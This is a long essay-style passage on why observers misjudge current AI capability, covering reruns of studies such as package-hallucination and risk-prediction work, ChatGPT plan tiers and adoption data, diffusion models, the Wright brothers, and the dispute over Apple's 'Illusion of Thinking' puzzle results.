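One good example comes from software security. Language models sometimes tell programmers to install packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill it with malware. A study of 2024 models found invented names in 5.2% of package mentions from commercial models and 21.7% from open ones, whose weights anyone can download. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same roughly 40,000 prompts. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the original study. The main warning still held after two model generations, but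 two details had changed. The one open model in the new test did as well as the commercial ones, and Python, previously the safer of the two programming languages tested, was now the riskier for every model.

Like the study it updates, this rerun did not test the most capable systems available. Churilov used GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, and ran the two Claude models without extended reasoning. None of the models had to install the packages they recommended, which would have exposed the invented ones. The results cover only fairly cheap models answering in one attempt, and a coding agent that runs its own code might do much better.

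In a second case, the conclusions changed within about a month. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked models to write programs that predict risk, such as the risk to a child if social services do not step in. The records include children who did better because their families received help, so a program trained on all the records would rate similar children as safe. The usual remedy is to train the program only on cases without intervention, which works if the records capture why some families received help and others did not. The researchers tested six models in August 2026 and then five newer ones available in September.

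| Task, with no hint in the prompt | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The percentages give the share of responses whose code dealt with the problem. The general conclusion that models do not do this reliably without guidance still holds, especially in healthcare. But once the prompt explained how the decisions affected the outcomes, almost all the newer models' programs were right, while the earlier models had mixed results with the same explanation. Analysts following a paper based on the August tests alone would have written more detailed instructions than they needed by September.

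Results were also mixed in mental health. *CARE-MH* (2026) describes reruns of several benchmarks in which newer models replaced ones that companies had withdrawn. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 when the answers being graded came from the original sources, but changed a great deal when newer models wrote the answers. On one benchmark the researchers also replaced the AI graders, and the newer graders gave the same text lower marks. A rerun that changes both the tested model and the grader can therefore make progress look smaller than it was.

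Sometimes a study cannot be rerun because the company has retired the model. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), which repeated an earlier study, had to finish its experiments with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic retired it. A model can also change while keeping the same name. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply complicated rules, several results did not recur six weeks later with the same prompts and harness, although the company had announced no new version. At least one of those results rested on only 11 cases, so chance may explain some of the difference.

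Iacono expects rankings of models and statements about what AI can and cannot do to become outdated fastest. Patterns of error may last longer, and findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot, may last longest. The reruns fit this only loosely, because the warning about invented packages still held while the pattern across programming languages reversed. There are far too few reruns to estimate what share of published negative findings would no longer hold for a current model.

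### What better reporting would fix

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject any paper that doesn't state all three of the following: the exact model version, whether the conclusions concern the best available models or a particular tier, and whether reasoning was on. Researchers could usually report these in two sentences in the methods section. The date of testing is on the full checklist but isn't one of these three requirements, though a companion document treats it as essential. It should be compulsory, because much of the audit's own uncertainty comes from missing dates.

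With this information, a reader could see that a finding concerns GPT-4o mini without reasoning in March 2025, and a later researcher could repeat the test. The checklist wouldn't make the model any newer, pay for access to a better one, or help readers who see only the headline. Rules without enforcement have also had limited effect. CONSORT-AI, a standard for medical trials, already requires trials to report the algorithm's version, yet in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data, only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract. Some of the others may have given it in the full text.

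Iacono's proposal goes further. Researchers would choose a small set of important cases in advance, such as the hardest or the most safety-critical, and run them on a successor model if a newer release might change the conclusion. They would publish the outcome as a dated supplement and leave the original analysis unchanged. This would test the conclusion itself for much less than the cost of a full rerun, but nobody has yet checked whether a small set reliably predicts the full result. For trials, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as replaceable, so that researchers can switch to a newer one partway through. That would keep the trial current, but the results would describe a mixture of models, and a trial large enough to measure each one separately would cost more.

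## How access and diffusion limit what people see

People who have tried a chatbot tend to judge AI by what it did for them. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, argued that this explains much of the disagreement about what AI can do. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, often the year before, and remembered its silly mistakes. Another paid for the newest models and used them professionally in *coding agents* such as Codex and Claude Code, which work on software by themselves. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other, as The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* recounts. ChatGPT's voice mode did fail at simple questions, but Codex could also spend an hour restructuring a whole code base.

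Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) adds a third group, people who understand AI and want nothing to do with it, so someone who avoids these products may still understand them.

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the voice mode used a much older and weaker model, even though people naturally expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. When asked when its training data ended, it said April 2024, and Willison (2026) concluded that it was a model from the era of GPT-4o. If it was about as capable as GPT-4o, then Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, had a time horizon roughly 100 times as long.

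OpenAI replaced its voice model on 8 July 2026. The new model passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 and reports the answers. Willison (2026), who had tried it for some weeks, was very impressed. But free users got a smaller version, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (2026).

### Which model people get

Written chat also has tiers. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed these models for each plan at the end of October 2026. The Go plan costs $8 a month in the United States, and the two Pro plans cost $100 and $200.

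| Plan | Best model in ordinary chat | Best model in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Pro | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |

Free ChatGPT users get Luna, the smallest model of its family. They can press a "Think" button for harder questions, but this only makes Luna reason for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* concluded in August that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, and that many didn't realise this because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous free model. Both statements are true, because a free user's experience can improve every few months and still be a poor guide to what the best models can do.

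Most ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in early 2026 and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or between 5 and 6% of users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. Even those who subscribe may not get a better model. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that OpenAI expected tens of millions of subscribers to move down to the cheaper Go plan during 2026. By October, Go users had the same chat model as people who paid nothing.

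In March, Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI and found that 49% had used no AI service in the previous week. Only 4% paid for ChatGPT themselves, and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. Of the 165 subscribers, 30% weren't sure which version they had. A quarter of people who had used AI that week didn't know whether a service had ever switched them to a weaker or slower model. These people could not say which model their opinion of AI was based on.

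### Who used reasoning, and who used agents

Access to a better model makes little difference if people don't use it. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a *router*, a program that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few days later that the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who were already paying for access to reasoning models, from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had been choosing reasoning models from the menu before then.

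The change of default probably caused most of that rise, though Altman's figures don't separate its effect from curiosity about a new release. Four months later OpenAI reversed the default for free and Go users, so that from 11 December the fast GPT-5.2 Instant answered their questions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Cost was one likely reason. Another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, is that reasoning can take minutes and most users don't want to wait. OpenAI has not published comparable daily figures since.

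OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report written largely for governments, tries to measure that overhang. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens its models used for Plus subscribers. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. Among active users of the Enterprise plan, which companies buy for their staff, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

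These figures are at best a rough guide. The sevenfold ratio compares two kinds of customer, and OpenAI acknowledges that neither may be near the limit of what the models can do. People who mostly ask simple questions also don't need long reasoning, so they aren't missing anything. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates heavy use of reasoning with productivity and doesn't mention that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The Enterprise figure also means that 86% of those users had tried reasoning at least once.

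The difference is much larger for agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed who used Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. OpenAI employed or paid most of the researchers, but the figures are not flattering to the company.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
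| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

If fewer than 1% of personal users produced 16.5% of the tokens, the average Codex user must have produced at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average person did in ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, these groups would look alike, because they all had access to much the same models. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use and constantly exchange tips, but they also work on the product, so they would be unusual in any case. The study leaves out Claude Code and other rivals, but Ipsos' poll, which covered all services, also found low adoption. Only 9% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had ever used a system that completes tasks autonomously.

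The number of people using AI agents is growing fast. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users at the start of June. By late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, its newer counterpart for office tasks, together had more than 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That was about 3% of the 1.2 billion who used ChatGPT as a whole.

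Most people therefore hadn't used the kind of system that impressed Karpathy's second group, which supports the first half of his account. The second half, that people have lower opinions of AI because they use weaker products, is plausible but largely untested, because pollsters who ask what AI can do rarely record which model the respondent has used.

### Why progress is easy to miss in ordinary use

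Karpathy gave a further reason for the disagreement, which applies even to people who pay $200 a month. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. Developers train a model by letting it attempt a problem many times, checking each attempt automatically, and making the approaches that succeeded more likely. They can check a program by running tests on it, but they have no similar check for whether a letter of condolence is good. Karpathy added that companies concentrate on technical work because business customers pay well for it.

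Most AI users have never used it for technical work. In Ipsos' poll, 80% of users had used AI to look up information or ask for recommendations and 59% to write or edit text, while 37% had ever used it for technical work such as mathematics, data analysis or programming.

The length of the tasks people request also matters. We can get a rough idea of the effect from METR's curve, using the time horizons of GPT-4o (nine minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) and the steepness of 0.6 estimated earlier.

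| Length of task for a skilled human | Success with GPT-4o | Success with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 79% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 14% | 70% |

Someone who sets only one-minute tasks would find that the AI now makes far fewer mistakes. They wouldn't learn from this that it can now also do most three-hour tasks, because they never set one. The curve describes software tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to recipes or travel plans, but anyone who asks only short questions will likewise miss what the model can do on longer tasks.

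On short factual questions, the free model may not be much worse than the paid one. In an internal test of questions on finance, medicine and law, OpenAI found that the share of answers with at least one factual error was 62% lower for Luna than for GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free model, and 68% lower for the paid GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, a free user gets most of the improvement. But The Decoder found an obvious difference between the tiers in its own testing, and cited a data analysis that an Instant model got completely wrong and its larger counterpart did not. Upgrading would probably change a casual user's opinion only if they also tried harder tasks.

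### Models that outsiders cannot try

Companies keep some models for their own staff or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and no subscription gives access to them. Other models reach the public late. OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, and the released version differed from the one behind the December scores. For almost four months, nearly everyone who had an opinion of o3 had never used it. At METR's latest rate, a wait that long puts outsiders about one doubling of the time horizon behind before they can begin to learn what the model does.

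### How people learn about a new technology

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a new technology. *Awareness-knowledge* is knowing that it exists, *how-to knowledge* is knowing how to use it properly, and *principles-knowledge* is understanding why it works. A lawyer may have heard that AI agents can review contracts (awareness) without knowing which plan includes one, which files to give it or how to check the result (how-to). If she also knew that models improve fastest where answers can be checked (principles), she could guess which parts of her work to try next. News coverage mostly supplies awareness, and people can have that with little how-to knowledge, like the 30% of subscribers who didn't know their own plan.

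*The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (Ryan and Gross, 1943), the classic study in the field, draws on interviews with farmers about a new maize seed that yielded roughly 20% more. The seed became available in 1928. Only about a tenth of the farmers had planted it by 1933, and nearly all had by 1941, although most had heard of it years before they used it. They usually first heard about it from a salesman, but their neighbours did more to persuade them, and even then they tended to try it on a small plot first.

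In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig studied Indian farmers who were adopting high-yield wheat and rice. The new seeds had to be handled differently, and not knowing how was a significant barrier to adoption. Farmers made more profit from the seeds as they and their neighbours gained experience. This gave each farmer a reason to wait and learn from others' mistakes, so the village learned more slowly than it could have.

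People also learn about AI from each other, as OpenAI's staff do when they exchange tips. But while a farmer could see his neighbour's crop from the road, a colleague's hour with a coding agent is invisible unless she talks about it. Farmers' lessons also stayed true for longer. If a colleague reports that AI can't handle the firm's spreadsheets, her advice may be wrong after the next release, and people who trust her have no reason to try again.

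### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the standard equation for the spread of a new product in 1969. Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have already bought it, and F' the rate at which F grows:

F' = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to buy. Some of them buy because of advertising or news, at a rate p that doesn't depend on anyone else. Others imitate earlier buyers, at a rate q multiplied by F, so this influence grows as the product spreads. Starting from F = 0, the solution after t years is

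F = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) averaged 213 applications of models of this kind and found p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. Setting F to one half gives

time to reach half = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) = ln(14.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.5 years

| Time since launch | Share of eventual buyers reached |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 1.6% |
| 1 year | 3.6% |
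| 3 years | 15% |
| 6.5 years | 50% |
| 11.8 years | 90% |

Suppose knowledge of what a particular model can do spread like this, and its maker replaced it after six months. Fewer than one in 50 of the people who would eventually have learned what the model can do would know by then. For half of them to know by then, both p and q would have to be 13 times as large.

People don't have to learn about every model in turn, however. Someone who has ignored three releases can try the fourth and be up to date the same day. If a group always takes about the same time to learn of a new model, it stays about that far behind. It catches up only if progress slows or its members learn faster.

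AI products can also spread faster than refrigerators, because news of a release goes round the world within hours and trying a chatbot costs nothing. Rutgers found that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. The average Bass curve gives roughly 20% by that point, even if everyone eventually adopts. Codex spread more slowly than the curve. Its first version came out in April 2025, so the curve would have reached about 4% by June 2026, but fewer than 1% of active personal users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because many ChatGPT users will never want a coding agent, and the first version ran only on the command line, which few people outside programming use. Still, people seem to have learned about chatbots much faster than they have learned to use agents.

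The biggest difference is that AI products can update automatically. A farmer had to buy new seed, but OpenAI moved its free users from GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna without their doing anything. People who use ChatGPT regularly therefore get better answers whether or not they follow the news. But the name and the screen stay much the same, so they may keep asking what they have always asked. Updates also don't change the opinion of someone who tried ChatGPT in 2024, was unimpressed and never went back.

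### Disbelief in the Wright brothers

People can also hear the news promptly and not believe it. Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered aeroplane flights in December 1903. By October 1905 they could stay up for 39 minutes and cover 24 miles, circling a field near Dayton, Ohio. In January 1906 an article in *Scientific American*, "The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances", argued that if such sensational flights had taken place, American reporters would surely have found out about them.

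The argument relied on a plausible but false assumption about reporters. Local people had watched the flights, and an eyewitness had published a detailed account a year earlier in *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, a magazine for beekeepers, but the national press had not followed it up. *Scientific American* then wrote to witnesses and accepted the Wrights' claims before the end of 1906. Many French aviators doubted the claims until Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans for less than two minutes in August 1908, nearly three years after the 24-mile flight. Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent French doubter, admitted almost at once that he had done the brothers an injustice.

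The Wright brothers were partly to blame for people's doubts about their aeroplane. They didn't fly between October 1905 and May 1908, and they refused to show the machine to buyers who hadn't signed a contract, because they feared somebody would copy it. Other inventors had made false claims, and Samuel Langley's government-funded aeroplane had fallen into the Potomac days before the Wrights succeeded. Someone in Paris who couldn't see the machine or question a witness had fair reasons to doubt that it flew.

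When an AI company announces remarkable results from a model nobody else can use, outsiders are in a position similar to Archdeacon's. They are better off than he was if METR or AISI has tested the model. They can also write to witnesses, as *Scientific American* did. The Wrights' case doesn't show how often doubters are wrong, because most of the inventors whose machines never flew have been forgotten.

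### Abilities found after release

Sometimes nobody knows what a model can do, including the company that made it. In March 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In late May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which any customer could have done in March, raised the model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

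A later case comes from the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which a public website tracks. In early January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, to solve problem 728 with a computer-checked proof. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the Pro version had been on sale for about four weeks, and nobody had known that it could contribute to such a proof.

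The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt. He also noted that similar results with similar methods already existed, and the website's community had only recently worked out the problem's intended meaning. Probably few people had tried the corrected version, so it may have been much easier than its status as an open problem suggests. Its difficulty hardly matters for measuring how late people discover what a model can do, because the model could already solve it in December.

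How long an ability stays hidden depends on how many people try for it. If n people a week attempt something, each with a chance s of success, and they can recognise a success when they see one, then

average wait in weeks = 1 / (n × s)

If ten people each make one attempt a week, and each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing an ability, the ability takes ten weeks on average to appear. If the next model arrives after six months, the group would have made 260 attempts by then, and an ability that appears on average once in 260 attempts would have a 37% chance of never having been seen. OpenAI offered GPT-5.2 Pro only on its more expensive plans and to developers who paid for each use, which kept the number of attempts small. According to Axios, Anthropic found in March 2026 that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, so the people most likely to discover a new ability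 are also a small part of the public.

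## How observers misread failures and discount claims

People who try a new model soon see it fail at something, and many conclude that it can't do that kind of task at all. Sometimes they are right, but how the task was set can also cause a failure. Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades.

*Competence* is what a creature knows or can do, and *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in 1965. When a native speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", nobody concludes that she doesn't know English.

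### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should treat machines the way they treat babies and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall.

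The same approach can confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

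Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, applied the distinction to language models. They observed that researchers often ask whether a model's success was genuine but seldom ask the same about its failures. They call the assumption that a failure always means a missing ability *auxiliary oversight*. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

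Another of their cases is harder to settle. Models matched average people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which the models did badly without a program to help them.

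The distinction could excuse any failure, because a defender can always imagine some hidden obstacle. The remedy is to name the obstacle, remove it and test again, as Nim's teachers did. Capability is also a stricter notion than competence. It covers only what a system can do under the best practical conditions, because an ability that no practical setup can bring out makes no difference to anybody.

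Millière and Rathkopf call a second mistake *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model can't really do a task if its method differs from a human's. A model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on sums that weren't in the table.

Slogans such as "just autocomplete" encourage this mistake. Models do first learn to predict the next word, but Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this doesn't fully describe a product that also has further training and tools. Similarly, in April 2026 the AI policies of two journal publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, still stated that AI systems can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would rather the policies named specific tasks and stated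 how reliably the systems perform them.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which became the most widely discussed case of AI failing to reason. The team tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves.

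The models solved the small puzzles, but on the Tower of Hanoi they began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they also reasoned for less time, although they had most of their token budget left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers.

Many readers went further than Apple's paper did. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes an entrepreneur who said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models don't reason at all. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

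Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus 4 had written. He objected that long solutions ran into output limits, and that models sometimes stopped on purpose to keep an answer short. When he asked for a program that prints the solution, several models got 15 disks right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also noticed that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which had no solution because the boat held only three people.

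Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, according to The Decoder. Marcus used this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* against people who had cited the reply as a refutation of Apple's findings. He saw the Apple result as another demonstration that neural networks struggle with anything too unlike their training data.

The joke nevertheless contained a correct objection. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs. They explained that larger groups need a bigger boat, which makes a different puzzle, but they did not acknowledge that the dropped crossings were unsolvable. They added that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

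The objection about output limits is much weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks, but the models were failing at eight. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255, so the models had not simply stopped early.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then removed both obstacles. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but a boat that size makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross and one can come back, over and over. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work.

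The results for the Tower of Hanoi depend enormously on what the tester asks for.

| What the models had to do | Result | Moves in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Write every move in one answer (Shojaee and colleagues) | failures begin at 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Write a few moves at a time (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | failures begin at about 8 disks | 255 |
| Write a program (Lawsen) | 15 disks solved | 32,767 |
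| Choose one move at a time, with voting (Meyerson and colleagues) | 20 disks solved | 1,048,575 |

The last row comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system showed a model only the current position, asked for the next move, and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, then

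chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake within 500 moves. If it voted on each move until one answer led by four votes, it would have about a 99% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Small models without a reasoning mode were good enough. But the researchers had decided beforehand how to divide up the work, so this is more evidence about models' ability to carry out a plan than about their ability to make one.

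Shojaee and colleagues don't accept a program as an answer, because the algorithm is well known and a model could repeat it without understanding it. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided. But the program counts when judging what AI can do, since anyone who needed the moves would let the model write one. The paper also had no human comparison group, and few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

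### What the collapse was, and what later models did

The suddenness of the collapse had seemed like evidence against real reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model that reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, while one that matches patterns should break down abruptly.

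Small errors that build up can also produce an abrupt fall. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that noise accumulates as a model works through a long, repetitive task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, the noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions it reduces to

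accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose a model solves the Tower of Hanoi 99% of the time with some number of disks. Each further disk roughly doubles c, so its accuracy falls to 68%, then 25%, then 7%. On a chart this would look like a collapse, although the model works in the same way throughout. It might also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, if the models already knew it and went wrong in carrying it out. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one.

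If models fail long tasks because of errors at individual steps, small gains in accuracy per step let them complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a long task models could execute. GPT-5 executed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, executed 432.

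Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, without tools. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, both from late 2025, did well on River Crossing, where the other models often failed. GPT-5 Pro had the best overall result, solving about 80% of the puzzles, but it failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. The Sudoku results look suspicious. Nearly every model failed even the easiest level, and GPT-5 Pro passed only that one. But GPT-5 Pro solved hard formal logic problems, and one can rewrite any Sudoku as a formal logic problem. When a model fails an easy version of a task it otherwise does well, a tester should first suspect the answer format or the checker.

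Apple was therefore right that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves by themselves. Many readers concluded more broadly that AI can't reason, but that did not follow, and in July 2025 models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes later work from the Santa Fe Institute in which models solved visual analogy puzzles by superficial shortcuts. Such shortcuts are a real reason to doubt a success because they may fail on new puzzles, but a method isn't suspect merely because it differs from ours.

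### Right answers marked wrong

A correct response looks like a failure when the puzzle is unsolvable or the answer key is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked a sample of questions from the widely used MMLU benchmark. They estimated that about 6.5% of all its questions contain an error, such as a wrong key or two defensible answers. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty.

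Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort results more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, only about 5% of its recorded failures are correct answers that the key rejects. If it answers 95% correctly, about half are. Scores also level off at around 95%, because even a model that answers every question correctly loses points where the key is wrong, and an observer could easily mistake this ceiling for the limit of what models can do. The only way to tell whether the model or the key is wrong is to have an expert read the failures.

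### Why one failure misleads

People can judge each other from a few examples of what they can do because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can't count the shapes in a picture, for instance, probably can't write good software. AI abilities go together differently. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 11%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it was among the strongest models at programming. All six ran at their highest effort settings, so this weakness looks real, but we can infer very little from it about how well they program.

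In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

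For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's minds about how it would do on the other. The changes people did make were regular enough for a small language model, trained on their judgements, to predict fairly well. This small model predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, people were more likely to revise their view of a model's ability in chemistry if it got an easy question about colour wrong than if it got the question right, which hardly changed their view.

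This could explain why a silly mistake damages a model's reputation so much. But Vafa and colleagues mainly found that people expected too much of the larger models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's real results, with a heavy penalty for relying on wrong answers. For a cautious user who wants 99% confidence, GPT-4 did worst of eight models, scoring 0.379, while the far weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. The difference is small and the models are old, but the same habit of generalising can evidently produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

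A later study, Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI*, provides more direct evidence for underestimation. It found that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, people take this as strong evidence that it is bad in general, and when it succeeds at a task humans find hard, they take this as strong evidence that it is good. Both inferences can be wrong. The study also included a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. People trusted the chatbot less and were less willing to use it again when its answers were unhelpful in a way a human adviser's would not be than when they were equally unhelpful but closer to what people had asked.

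### Four other psychological explanations

Other explanations for underestimating AI have good experiments behind them, but the experiments were mostly about something else.

People are bad at extending exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants series such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five successive years, and asked for the value five years later. The series multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is around 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. Someone who last looked at AI a year ago faces a similar problem when guessing what it can do now. The expert panel that expected METR's time horizon to grow more slowly than any published trend may have made this mistake, but its members may also have had reasons to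 expect a slowdown. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether this bias affects beliefs about current AI.

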